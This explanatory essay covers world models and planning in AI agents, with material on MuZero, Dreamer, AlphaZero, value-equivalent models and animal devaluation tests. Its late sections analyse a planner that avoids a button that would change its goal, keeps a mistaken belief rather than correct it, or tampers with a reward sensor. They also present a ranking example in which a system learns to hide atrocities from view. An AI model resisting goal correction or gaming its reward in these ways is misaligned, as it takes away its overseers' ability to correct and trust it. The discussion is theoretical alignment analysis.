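Twenty attempts make a goal of depth 41, because each attempt takes two steps and the first turn takes one. With δ at 0.4, the bound is about 0.13 for 20 attempts and about 0.04 for 200. An agent that often fails can still reveal accurate probabilities if it handles deep enough goals. Rare events are an exception, because the error can be much larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent need not have learned about rare events.

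Agents that pursue only goals for the next step do not need a world model. Suppose two buttons open the door with the same probability. Pressing either one is optimal if the goal is to have the door open at the next step, whether that probability is 1 per cent or 99 per cent. Richens and colleagues generalise this in a second theorem. For any policy, they can construct a world where all actions have the same effects, with any probabilities they choose, and the policy is optimal for immediate goals. So the policy alone can't be used to narrow down any transition probability.

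The experiment used an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and the agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. A simplified version of the procedure, with a maximum goal depth of 10, recovered the environment's transition probabilities from the least experienced agents with an average error of 0.171. The error was 0.031 with the most experienced agents and a maximum depth of 200 or more. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the procedure still worked well on average.

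These agents planned with explicit world models, so the experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's behaviour when the agent has one. It doesn't test whether agents trained without an explicit model develop one anyway.

Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with the one about causal models and point out that an agent needs less knowledge to pursue new goals than to cope with a changed environment. A robot that can predict rain and wet roads one step ahead may be able to plan perfectly without knowing which causes the other, as long as nobody interferes with the rain or the road.

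### Random choices and hidden states

The proof so far requires an agent that sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions. If the agent chooses at random, the experimenter looks for the point at which turning left becomes more likely than turning right. This works only if δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a coin before every first turn, and otherwise acts perfectly, succeeds half the time and so is always at least half as good as the best agent, but the experimenter can't learn anything about the door from its choices.

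Hidden states make little difference to the proof. With no deadline, a robot that can't tell where it is can move at random until it eventually reaches the door and presses the button, so it is as likely to succeed as a robot that sees everything. The first turn is still the only step that requires knowledge.

This makes the extension less impressive than it sounds, as Cifuentes partly acknowledges. The goals refer to the true states of the world, so the robot can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal robot wouldn't need to know any of the probabilities. Cifuentes also notes that the result might fail if the agent had to save time, which matters here because accounts of cheap simulation are about agents that have to act in time.

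Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The formal version of "at most 13 openings in 20 attempts, or more than 13" lists every possible order of openings and failures, about a million in all, but goals with only two alternatives are enough. For instance, an optimal robot would rather bet on three openings in a row (a probability of 0.343) than on one failure (0.3), but would rather bet on one failure than on four openings in a row (0.240). These two choices show that the door opens between 68 and 73 per cent of the time. With goals of this kind, the error for an optimal deterministic agent shrinks roughly in proportion to log n/n, faster than in the original theorem's general bound.

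### From behaviour to structure

A lookup table can satisfy all of these theorems. For the door, the table's first moves for k from 0 to 20 would be "right" fourteen times and then "left" seven times. These 21 entries inefficiently record the robot's switching point, which would take fewer than five bits to write down directly. The table contains the information the theorem requires, but no part of it predicts what the door will do. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

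An agent could also do without a stored model by computing more. It might keep a record of everything it has seen and, whenever someone gives it a goal, count from that record how often the door opened. It would behave just like an agent that remembers the figure of 70 per cent, but someone inspecting it between goals wouldn't find that figure. One reply is that the agent builds a small model every time it counts. That seems fair, but the model may then exist only briefly, and an inspector would have to look at the right moment to find it.

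The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a robot can treat the world as its own best model and look instead of predicting. This works well when looking is quick and mistakes do little harm. Looking doesn't help with the goals in the extraction procedure, because the robot has to commit itself before the first attempt.

Real agents may also exceed the theorem's limit on failure. If an agent fails completely at even one of the goals the theorem covers, δ becomes 1 and the guarantee disappears. The experiment suggests that low average failure may be enough, but it covered only one type of small environment. An agent trained for a single job has much less reason to learn how its world works in general. Some planning programs learn to predict only how valuable future positions will be.

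Alex Altair has worked on the agent-structure problem, which is to find conditions under which a system that behaves like an agent must also have the structure of one, with parts that model and plan. A natural condition is a limit on the length of the system's description. A table that responds well in many environments would be far too long to qualify, so any system that qualifies must produce its responses in a more compact way. But a length limit doesn't exclude a short program that recomputes everything from a diary or searches through all possible programs. Excluding those as well would require a limit on computation, for the same reasons that led Levin and others to add running time to description length.

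Thane Ruthenis's argument in *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* applies only to worlds complicated enough to need many models. In a world as simple as the vacuum cleaner's two squares, a few fixed rules may work as well as a model and take less computation. The argument is about what training will tend to favour, so it is less certain than a theorem, but it does concern the agent's internal structure.

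### Tests on trained predictors

Researchers can also look for world models in networks that already exist. The best-known early case is Othello-GPT, a GPT model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2022 to predict legal moves in Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip their opponent's. Its training data contained only lists of moves, not boards. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a chosen fact from a network's internal activity, and found that the activity recorded which discs were where. When they altered the activity to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position, even for boards unlike any in its training data. Richens and Everitt compare this to a causal model.

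The alterations are the most important evidence that part of the network works as a model. A probe alone might pick up information the network never uses, but changing unused information wouldn't change the predicted moves.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested networks by giving them small amounts of data on a new task. A network that has learned how planets move, for example, should be able to learn the forces on them from little data. Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation it accounted for) above 0.9999.

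They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, showing it 1 per cent of the true forces for our own solar system. Its predictions were poor. In a larger test, they used a program to search for the formula for gravity that best fitted the network's answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

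Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. The networks nearly always chose legal moves, but when the researchers trained one to draw the whole board, it often got squares wrong. The wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The network seems to have kept enough information about the board for the task it was trained on, without reliably distinguishing positions that allow the same moves. Networks that made better use of the board in these tests also did better on new tasks, such as identifying which colour had more discs.

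These results don't contradict the theorems. The orbit network had only one task, and the theorems apply to agents that can handle many goals or many changes to their world. The network is also a world model in the basic sense, because it predicts the next observation. But it lacked a single description of the planets' state that it could apply to other questions. How much computation a representation saves depends on the question, and there is no particular reason to expect a network trained on positions to represent forces.

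The network's design may also be part of the explanation. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network started with unrelated codes for neighbouring bins, so it had to learn from the data which positions were close together, and it only partly succeeded. When Liu and colleagues used a linear fit to recover the coordinates from the codes, the R² was 0.86 and circular orbits came out as fuzzy clouds. A network that represents positions this inaccurately would struggle to work out distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

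Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks continuous coordinates, and added noise to the training data so that small errors wouldn't build up. They used simpler orbits, with one planet moving around a fixed sun. Networks given a long stretch of past positions learned to fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, much as Kepler did. Networks given only the most recent positions developed internal representations of Newton's forces. The number of past positions a network received therefore influenced which model it learned, even though both models can predict the planet's next position.

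## Planning: trying actions in a model before the world

An agent with a world model can plan by comparing possible actions in the model before acting. Suppose a robot must choose a sequence of ten actions, with three options at each step. There are 3^10, or 59,049, possible sequences. If each takes a minute to carry out, trying them all takes about 41 days. A model that predicts the result of a sequence in a millisecond can evaluate them all in about a minute. If the robot has already stored the best action for its situation, it can look that action up instead of planning.

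| Method | Time to decide | What the robot needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | about 41 days | a way to start again after each attempt |
| Planning in a model | about a minute | an accurate model |
| Stored answer | one step | earlier trials or planning |

The minute doesn't include the time it takes to learn the model, but that can be short. Suppose the robot can be in 50 situations, and each action always has the same result in a given situation. The model consists of 150 facts, one for each of the three actions in each situation. At six seconds per step, the robot can observe all of them in 15 minutes, or somewhat longer if it has to travel between situations. Planning saves so many trials because all 59,049 sequences are made up of the same 150 steps, which lets the robot evaluate sequences it has never tried.

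The robot can also avoid most of the computation. Simulating every sequence separately takes 590,490 predictions. Many sequences begin the same way, and predicting each shared beginning only once reduces the total to 88,572. Working backwards reduces it to 1,500. The robot first finds the best action in each of the 50 situations with one step left, then uses those results to find the best action with two steps left, and so on for ten rounds of 150 predictions each. This method, called dynamic programming, also leaves the robot with a stored answer for every situation.

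In reinforcement learning, a model-based method learns or uses a predictive model, while a model-free method learns a policy or a value function directly from experience. A value function estimates the total reward that will follow from a state. An amortised policy stores the results of earlier trials or planning so that later decisions are quick. Like the taxi that has only rules for when to turn, it may need retraining if its goal changes.

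### Dyna

Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991) combines trial and error, planning and a stored policy. After each real step, the agent updates its estimate of how good the action was and records the result in its model. It then picks situations and actions from memory, uses the model to predict what would follow, and learns from the predictions. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes Dyna as treating this synthetic data as real data.

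Suppose an agent walks along a ten-step corridor with a reward at the end. It estimates the value of each step from the reward it receives plus the value of the next step, and all its estimates start at zero. On the first run, only the last step gains any value. On the second run, the step before it does too, so the agent needs ten runs before its estimates favour setting off in the right direction. With Dyna, it can reach the same estimates after one run by replaying the other nine steps in its model, from last to first. If it replays steps at random, it needs more than nine replays, but the extra replays use only computation.

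### Tree search in AlphaZero

Neither dynamic programming nor Dyna's simplest form works for chess, because there are too many positions to list. A player has about 30 legal moves on average, so there are about 5.9 × 10^14 sequences of ten moves. AlphaZero (2017) examines a tiny part of the tree of possible moves. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains, a neural network guides the search by estimating the current position's value and assigning each move a probability, called a prior, before any search.

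The search consists of several hundred simulations. Each one starts from the current position and moves down the tree, at every point choosing the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value found so far after action a, P(a) is its prior, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a, and N is the total number of tries across all actions at that point. He and colleagues give this formula for AlphaZero's successor MuZero, which inherited much of its search. The number c starts at about 1.25.

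Suppose the search has tried move A 12 times and move B 4 times, with average values of 0.50 and 0.45 and priors of 0.6 and 0.4. Move A scores 0.50 + 0.23 = 0.73 and move B scores 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85, so the next simulation tries B, which has a lower average but less evidence behind it. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the search adds it and uses the network's value estimate instead of playing the game to the end. After the last simulation, AlphaZero favours the move it has tried most often.

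AlphaZero also uses these searches to train its network. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guesses, so AlphaZero plays games against itself using search and adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected and who won. This gradually turns planning into an amortised policy, which makes later searches more efficient because they start from better guesses.

### MuZero and its learned model

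AlphaZero needs the rules of the game to work out what position follows each move. MuZero learns a substitute for the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three learned functions:

- The representation function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state, s = h(observations).
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action and predicts a reward and the next hidden state, (r, s′) = g(s, a).
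- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and gives a prior over actions and a value, (p, v) = f(s).

MuZero applies h once to get the hidden state at the top of the tree. Each simulation then uses the scoring rule to choose actions down the tree until it reaches one that hasn't been tried from that point. It applies g to get the reward and a new hidden state, applies f to that state, and uses the results to update the averages along the path. For example, if the predicted rewards along the path are 1 and then 0, the value predicted for the last state is 5, and each step of delay reduces a reward's worth by 10 per cent, then the first action's average is updated with 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05.

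Training compares the model's predictions over five steps with what happened in real games. The predictions have to match the rewards, the moves that the search preferred and the eventual results, but a hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gets these values right.

With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. With 50 simulations, it set a new record on 57 Atari games. Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied the search time after training. In Go, MuZero matched a version of AlphaZero that used the true rules, even with searches of 10 seconds, about a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, more search helped only slightly, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero also played Atari games well using its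 policy network alone, which suggests that training had already given the network most of the benefit of search.

Jinke He and colleagues tested MuZero's model by training 80 agents on three simple tasks and comparing the rewards the model predicted for various policies with the rewards those policies earned. The less a policy resembled the one that had collected the training data, the worse the predictions were. This limits how much MuZero can discover by planning, because a much better policy would probably be unfamiliar. The prior reduces the problem by steering the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. Planning improved play in all three tasks, but He and colleagues note that the value network may account for part of the improvement.

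### Dreamer

The Dreamer agents practice inside a learned model. Their main predecessor is *World Models* (2018) by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits as the first work to make such practice succeed at scale from images. The first Dreamer (2020) learns a model from real experience, then generates imaginary experience in the model's compressed states and uses it to train a policy and a value function.

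For each imagined step, Dreamer calculates a target for the value function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it as

V(t) = r(t) + γ · [(1 − λ) · v(t + 1) + λ · V(t + 1)],

where r(t) is the predicted reward, v is the current value estimate and γ makes later rewards count for less. If λ is 0, the target relies on the value estimate after a single imagined step. If λ is 1, it uses the imagined rewards all the way to the end of the sequence. Values in between balance errors in the value function against errors in the model.

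*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2023) applied Dreamer to physical robots without a hand-built simulator. A four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour.

The latest version, Dreamer 4, practises only in its model. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft. Its task was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 found one in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 hour-long attempts and made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29 per cent. Earlier agents had found diamonds by practising in the game, but none had done it from recordings alone. An agent that used the same model but did not practise in it succeeded less often and took longer to reach the earlier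 milestones.

Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the model. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. The model generates 21 frames per second on one powerful graphics processor, while Minecraft runs at 20 on a home computer, so simulating the game this way saves real trials but not computation. This could still be worthwhile for a robot, because real trials are harder to get than computation.

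### What researchers now call a world model

When Dreamer acts, its trained policy picks an action directly, without first comparing imagined futures as MuZero does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts any use of a learned model to improve a policy or value function as a planning update, so in that sense Dreamer plans during training.

The term "world model" has become even looser. According to Zhu's introduction from October 2026, researchers use it for models of how actions change an environment, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. Zhu defines the term broadly to include any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions, so a world model need not represent actions.

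A model trained only on video can predict what will probably happen next, but it averages over whatever the people in the videos tend to do. An agent planning whether to turn left or right needs a separate prediction for each. One solution is to train another model that infers the action taken between two successive observations. The agent can then imagine a desirable future and work out which actions would lead to it, although some imagined futures may be impossible to reach.

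Zhu also describes Fast-WAM, a system that learns to predict video and actions together but skips the video prediction when it acts. It performs about as well as systems that still predict video when they act. Learning to predict the world seems to have improved its policy anyway. So an agent can have a world model, in today's sense of the term, without planning.

### Computation in training or at the moment of choice

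In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how much of a chess engine's search a network could store. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest engine, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict the estimates. To play, the transformer predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest chance, without working out any later positions.

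The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data. But against other programs its rating was only 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that had supplied the estimates. It also had trouble finishing games, because when several moves were almost certain to win, it could switch between different ways of winning without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose the move in such positions, so the games weren't played entirely without search.

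Search still added a lot to other programs in the same study. With 400 simulations per move, AlphaZero and a similar program, Leela Chess Zero, gained between 440 and 480 rating points over the better of their two networks used alone. A player with a lead of that size is expected to score about 93 per cent of the points. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search. But *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) notes that Stockfish 17, the strongest engine at the time, still relied on search.

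Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much computation during search can be replaced by computation during training. He trained about 200 AlphaZero agents to play Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. On a 9 × 9 board, an agent trained with ten times more computation could play equally well with about 15 times less computation per move. This surprised him, because he had expected search to require much less computation than training. His explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

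As with the shortcut for Rule 90, the extra training is worthwhile only if the agent uses it often enough. Suppose a training run takes as much computation as a billion searches. Making the run ten times larger adds the computation of 9 billion searches but saves 14/15 of a search on every move, so the savings match the extra computation after about 9.6 billion moves.

Language models that reason at length before answering involve the same choice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that extra computation while answering can let a smaller model beat a larger one on hard problems, though this depends on the task and on how the system searches and checks its work. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three ways to spend the computation: extending one chain of reasoning, sampling many complete answers and voting on or checking them, and searching through partial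 solutions. Searching through partial solutions is closest to AlphaZero's method. A single long chain of reasoning may or may not compare several options.

*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) works out how to train a model whose users will sample many answers. For a model with N parameters, D tokens of training data and k samples, it counts the total computation as

6ND + 2Nk.

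More training data increases only the computation used in training, while more parameters also increase the computation needed for every sample. As the number of samples k grows, the best choice shifts to a smaller model trained on far more data than usual. Suppose a large model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem and a model a quarter of its size has a 10 per cent chance. Four independent attempts by the small model take about as much computation as one by the large model, and there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one of them succeeds. The small model's advantage depends on having a way to identify a correct attempt.

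A system can also learn how much planning to do. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes a single model that proposes actions, generates pictures of their likely results and reasons about them before acting. Reinforcement learning, with a reward only for completing the task, then teaches the model when to imagine more alternatives.

### When plans fail

Planning relies on long chains of predictions, and errors build up along them. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time predicts ten steps in a row correctly about 90 per cent of the time, but 100 steps only 37 per cent of the time. The usual remedy is to carry out only the first action of a plan, observe the result and plan again, which engineers call model predictive control. The robot with three actions would then need about ten minutes of computation for its ten steps instead of one minute.

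Errors build up in stored policies too. Zhu notes that a policy trained to imitate people can make a small mistake that puts it in a situation those people never encountered, where it can make a bigger mistake.

A more serious problem is that planning tends to select plans whose value the model overestimates. Suppose one of the robot's 59,049 sequences is worth 3 points and the rest are worth nothing. The model estimates the good one correctly, but its estimates for the others have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. It will then rate about 80 of the worthless sequences above 3, and the robot will choose the one with the largest error. If the robot compared the good sequence with only two others, it would almost always choose correctly. So a more thorough search can lead to a worse decision, a problem decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. Errors in real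 models aren't independent, since similar plans share many of the same predictions, but a search can still find the plans a model overestimates.

Ha and Schmidhuber saw this happen in 2018. They trained an agent in a learned model of a video game where monsters throw fireballs and the score is the time survived. In the least random version of the model, the agent learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing. It survived for about 2,100 time steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game, no better than an agent acting at random. When they made the model's predictions more random, this stopped working reliably, and the agent survived for about 900 steps in the model and 1,100 in the game.

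Dreamer 4 includes several precautions against both kinds of failure. It adds a little noise to the frames the model builds on, so that the model learns to cope with its own small errors. It trains the model's predictions on ordinary stretches of play, because a model trained mostly on successes would predict success too often. It also penalises the policy for straying far from what the human players did.

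That penalty, like MuZero's prior, keeps the agent where its model is likely to be accurate, but it also makes the agent less likely to find a good strategy that nobody has tried. To explore such a strategy safely in the model, the agent first needs real data about it, and collecting that data requires some of the real-world trials that planning was supposed to avoid.

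## Where a planning agent's goal is stored

A planner predicts the results of its actions, but it also needs a way to tell which is best. In Russell and Norvig's taxi example, one taxi stores its destination separately, and the other has only rules for turning. Agents that learn can store their goals in less obvious places. One way to find the goal is to see how much of the agent a programmer has to alter to give it a different one.

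### Four agents in a maze

Suppose a small maze has three junctions. At junction A, left leads to junction B and right to junction C. At B, left leads to cheese and right to an empty dead end. At C, left leads to grapes and right to another empty dead end. An agent starts each run at A and has to fetch the cheese. Its designer then decides it should fetch the grapes instead.

The first agent is a lookup table with three entries: left at A, left at B and right at C. The last entry is arbitrary, because the agent never gets to C. Nothing in the table stands for cheese, so to send the agent to the grapes, a programmer has to work out the new route and reverse the entries for A and C.

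The second agent stores a value for each of the six turns, and each step of delay reduces a reward's worth by 10 per cent. The left turn at B is worth 1, the left turn at A is worth 0.9, and the others are worth 0. If the goal changes to the grapes, four of the six values have to change. The agent can learn the new values if the designer starts rewarding grapes. If it replaces each old estimate with the newest one, it needs two runs to unlearn the way to the cheese and, even with lucky guesses, two more to learn the way to the grapes.

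The third agent is a planner. Its model contains six facts about where the turns lead, and a separate reward function gives 1 for cheese and 0 for everything else. Before moving, it follows all four routes in the model and picks the best. The programmer changes only the reward function, and the agent goes straight to the grapes on its next run.

The fourth agent also plans, but its designer trained its model only to predict rewards and values, much as MuZero's designers did. While cheese was the goal, the grapes and the empty dead ends were all worth 0, so the model could make its predictions without distinguishing them. Four states ("start", "near the cheese", "cheese" and "nothing") are enough to predict every value correctly. A programmer won't find the grapes in such a model, and giving "nothing" a reward of 1 would make the empty dead ends look as good as the grapes.

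| Agent | What has to change | New experience needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 2 of 3 entries | none, if a programmer works out the route |
| Stored values | 4 of 6 values | at least four runs, unless a programmer calculates the values |
| Planner with a separate reward function | the reward function | none |
| Planner with a value-trained model | the model and its rewards | enough to tell the grapes from the empty dead ends |

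The third agent is so easy to redirect partly because the maze is tiny. A maze with 20 junctions along each route would have about a million routes, so a practical planner would stop searching early and estimate the rest from stored values, as AlphaZero does. Those values would still favour cheese after the programmer changed the reward function.

### The same test on animals

Psychologists have used a version of this test since the early 1980s, when Adams and Dickinson ran the classic experiments. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the usual design. Rats learn to press a lever for food pellets, with either moderate or extensive training. The experimenter then makes the pellets undesirable to half of the rats, by letting them eat their fill or by teaching them an aversion to the food. The other rats go through the same procedure with a different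 food. Finally, all the rats can press the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers pellets.

Withholding the pellets is essential because a rat that received one could learn from it that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, just as the second agent learns that the cheese no longer brings a reward. If a rat presses less without receiving any pellets, it must be combining two things it already knows, that the lever produces pellets and that it no longer wants them.

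After moderate training to press a lever for food pellets, rats press less if the experimenter has devalued the pellets. After extensive training, they press about as much as rats whose pellets were not devalued. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second a habit. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, an animal has the goal represented in memory when it performs a goal-directed action, but not when it performs a habit.

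The fourth agent would pass the basic version of the test. Its model has a state for cheese, and reducing that state's reward to 0 removes its reason to turn left. A harder version uses two levers and two foods. In *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility*, rats had an hour of free access to either pellets or sugar solution, followed by ten minutes with both levers and no food. The researchers calculated

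(V − D) / (V + D),

where V is the number of presses on the lever for the food that kept its value and D is the number on the other. A rat that presses 60 times and 20 times scores 0.5, and one that ignores the change scores about 0. To score well, a rat has to know which lever produces which food. A model trained only on value could merge two equally attractive foods into one state, so it might fail this version.

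Failing a devaluation test is harder to interpret than passing one, because an animal that ignores devaluation may have formed a habit or may not yet have learned what the lever does. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* found that rats ignored devaluation after 31 training sessions, as expected, but also after only two or eight. Rats with 16 sessions responded to it. When the researchers added an unfamiliar lever, the rats with 31 sessions reliably chose the one they knew, while the least trained rats showed little preference.

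### Models that are right only about value

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of what the fourth agent's model can leave out. Planning algorithms repeatedly update the value of a state s by the rule

new value of s = E[r + γ · v(s′)],

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, v is the current value estimate and γ discounts later rewards. The average depends on the policy and on the model's predictions. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value estimates, if they always produce the same updates. A planner that uses only those policies and estimates will behave identically with either model.

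An example in their appendix has three states, which we can imagine as rooms. A robot earns a point each time it enters room 1 or stays there for another step. From room 2 or room 3, it always returns to room 1. In room 1 it can choose action a or action b. The first row for each action gives the true probabilities, and the second comes from an invented model that is wrong about rooms 2 and 3:

| Action and model | Stay in room 1 | Go to room 2 | Go to room 3 |
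|---|---|---|---|
| a, true | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| a, invented | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| b, true | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| b, invented | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Rooms 2 and 3 have the same value because both lead straight back to room 1, so confusing them does no harm. With γ at 0.9, room 1 is worth 7.06 points in both models if the robot always chooses a and 6.10 if it always chooses b, so a is the better choice in both.

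If the designer instead rewards the robot for entering room 2, the robot will still choose a if it plans with the true model, but it will choose b if it plans with the invented one. With the invented model, it will enter room 2 on 12.5 per cent of its steps, compared with 28.6 per cent with the true model. The invented model was good enough only for the original goal. In this sense, a value-trained model already reflects the goal, and two designers with the same data but different goals could end up with different models.

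Grimm and colleagues recommend value-trained models because they make good use of limited memory. They consider a model that is too simple to be fully accurate because it must give rooms 1 and 3 equal probability. If the model is fitted to the robot's movements, it predicts that action a leads to room 1 only 30 per cent of the time, and a robot planning with it wrongly chooses b. If the model is trained on value, it predicts 50 per cent for room 1 and gives room 2 zero probability, but the robot correctly chooses a. In experiments with a ball-catching game, a walk through four rooms and a pole-balancing task, value-trained models also led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity.

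The more policies and value estimates a model has to work for, the fewer ways it can be wrong. In the three-room example, two suitable policies and three suitable value estimates rule out every model except the true one. This fits the theorem by Richens and colleagues that an agent able to pursue enough goals must encode accurate probabilities.

Grimm and colleagues suggest that MuZero's training may cover enough policies and value estimates for complex planning. Jinke He and colleagues tested this by removing MuZero's prior and value network from the search, so that it had to rely on the learned model alone. The search failed completely in a lunar landing task and the Atari game Breakout. In a pole-balancing task it worked to some extent, but much less well than the same search with the true model. These agents still had their original goals. A new goal would usually call for even less familiar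 behaviour, so changing only MuZero's rewards would probably not make it plan well for the new goal.

Training the model to predict more might help. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that MuZero's model became slightly more accurate when it was also trained to predict observations, although the agent's behaviour hardly changed. That experiment didn't involve a change of goal either, and the extra information should be most useful when the goal changes.

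### Judging changes by present values

So far the programmer has been free to edit the agent, but an agent that can predict an edit may plan to avoid it. Suppose the third agent's model includes the agent itself, and a button at A swaps the agent's reward function for one that favours grapes. The model predicts that the agent will go to the grapes after pressing the button. The agent scores that result with its current reward function, which gives grapes 0, so it fetches the cheese instead of pressing the button.

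This can happen without an instinct for self-preservation, as long as the agent looks far enough ahead. If the swap took effect only on the next run, and the agent planned one run at a time, pressing the button would make no difference to its score.

The same reasoning applies to a button that would make the agent believe there was cheese in an empty dead end. The model predicts that pressing it leads to an empty dead end and a mistaken agent, and the current reward function scores that outcome 0. If the reward function instead scores the reading on a cheese sensor, a plan to tamper with the sensor gets the maximum score. Whether the agent is protected against self-deception therefore depends on whether its goal refers to the cheese or to the sensor reading.

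*Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* extends the argument to an agent's beliefs. It describes an agent whose model wrongly predicts that certain forbidden actions end in disaster. The agent has enough evidence to discover the error, but it has to use the uncorrected model to judge whether to correct it. That model predicts that the corrected agent would take forbidden actions and disaster would follow, so the agent keeps the error. The essay presents this as a thought experiment, not as a way to make AI safe.

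Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, compares such an agent to a person who loves the moon. If a villain threatened to blow it up, this person wouldn't choose to believe that "the moon" was a paper circle on the ceiling, because that plan is terrible by their present values. A reader of Byrnes's plan pointed out that the argument also applies to someone who already thinks the paper circle is the moon. If they learned the truth, they would have to protect a distant rock, which is much harder, so learning it is a bad plan by their present values. So the planner protects whatever goal it has, including one its designers got wrong.

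### Goals that refer to parts of a model

Even the third agent's reward function depends partly on its model. It gives a reward of 1 for cheese, but a robot's camera supplies only coloured pixels. "Cheese" is a latent variable, meaning the model must infer it from the pixels.

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that most human values also concern latent variables. He represents a person as choosing the action a that maximises

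E[u(X) | a],

where X stands for the variables in the person's model of the world and u is the utility function. The person cares about the true values of X, not their own estimates. For example, they may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily, although they will never find out. The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to each of those variables, if anything does.

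Some variables correspond to nothing real. A person may value the happiness of ghosts, for example, but an AI system that wants to help can't make ghosts happy because they don't exist. Other variables have no counterpart in a better model. Suppose the maze robot has a single variable for "cheese", inferred from yellow blocks, and later learns a model with separate variables for colour and milk fat. The old reward function now refers to a variable that the new model lacks. Someone could translate "cheese" as "yellow block" or as "block containing milk fat". If every yellow block so far has been real cheese, both translations fit the robot's entire history, but they would give different rewards for a block of yellow wax.

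Letting people judge the results instead can teach a system the wrong goal. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds to rank. In one of these worlds, a genocide is taking place somewhere obscure, and the person doesn't notice. When mass graves do appear in the pictures, usually in news reports, the person ranks those worlds low. The system infers that people want to keep mass killings out of the news. Having people rank the system's actions would avoid the misleading pictures, but people can't predict all the consequences of those actions. Some actions may not fit their concepts at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted those of premodern people.

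Watching what people do isn't enough either, because their choices can't show how much they value the happiness of strangers whom those choices will never affect.

An AI system that plans with a person's model of the world inherits the person's mistakes, but if it plans with its own model, the variables in the person's utility function may not exist there. Wentworth sees some hope in concepts such as "tree". An observer can learn about other trees by examining one, so even an alien that wanted to predict things well would have reason to form the concept. It is less clear that this applies to "kindness" or "a good life", and finding a matching concept in another model still doesn't connect the goal to it.

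### Whether intelligence and goals are separable

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis (2012) is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The maze supports this, because planning well does not favour either food, and a designer could build any of the four agents to fetch grapes as skilfully as cheese.

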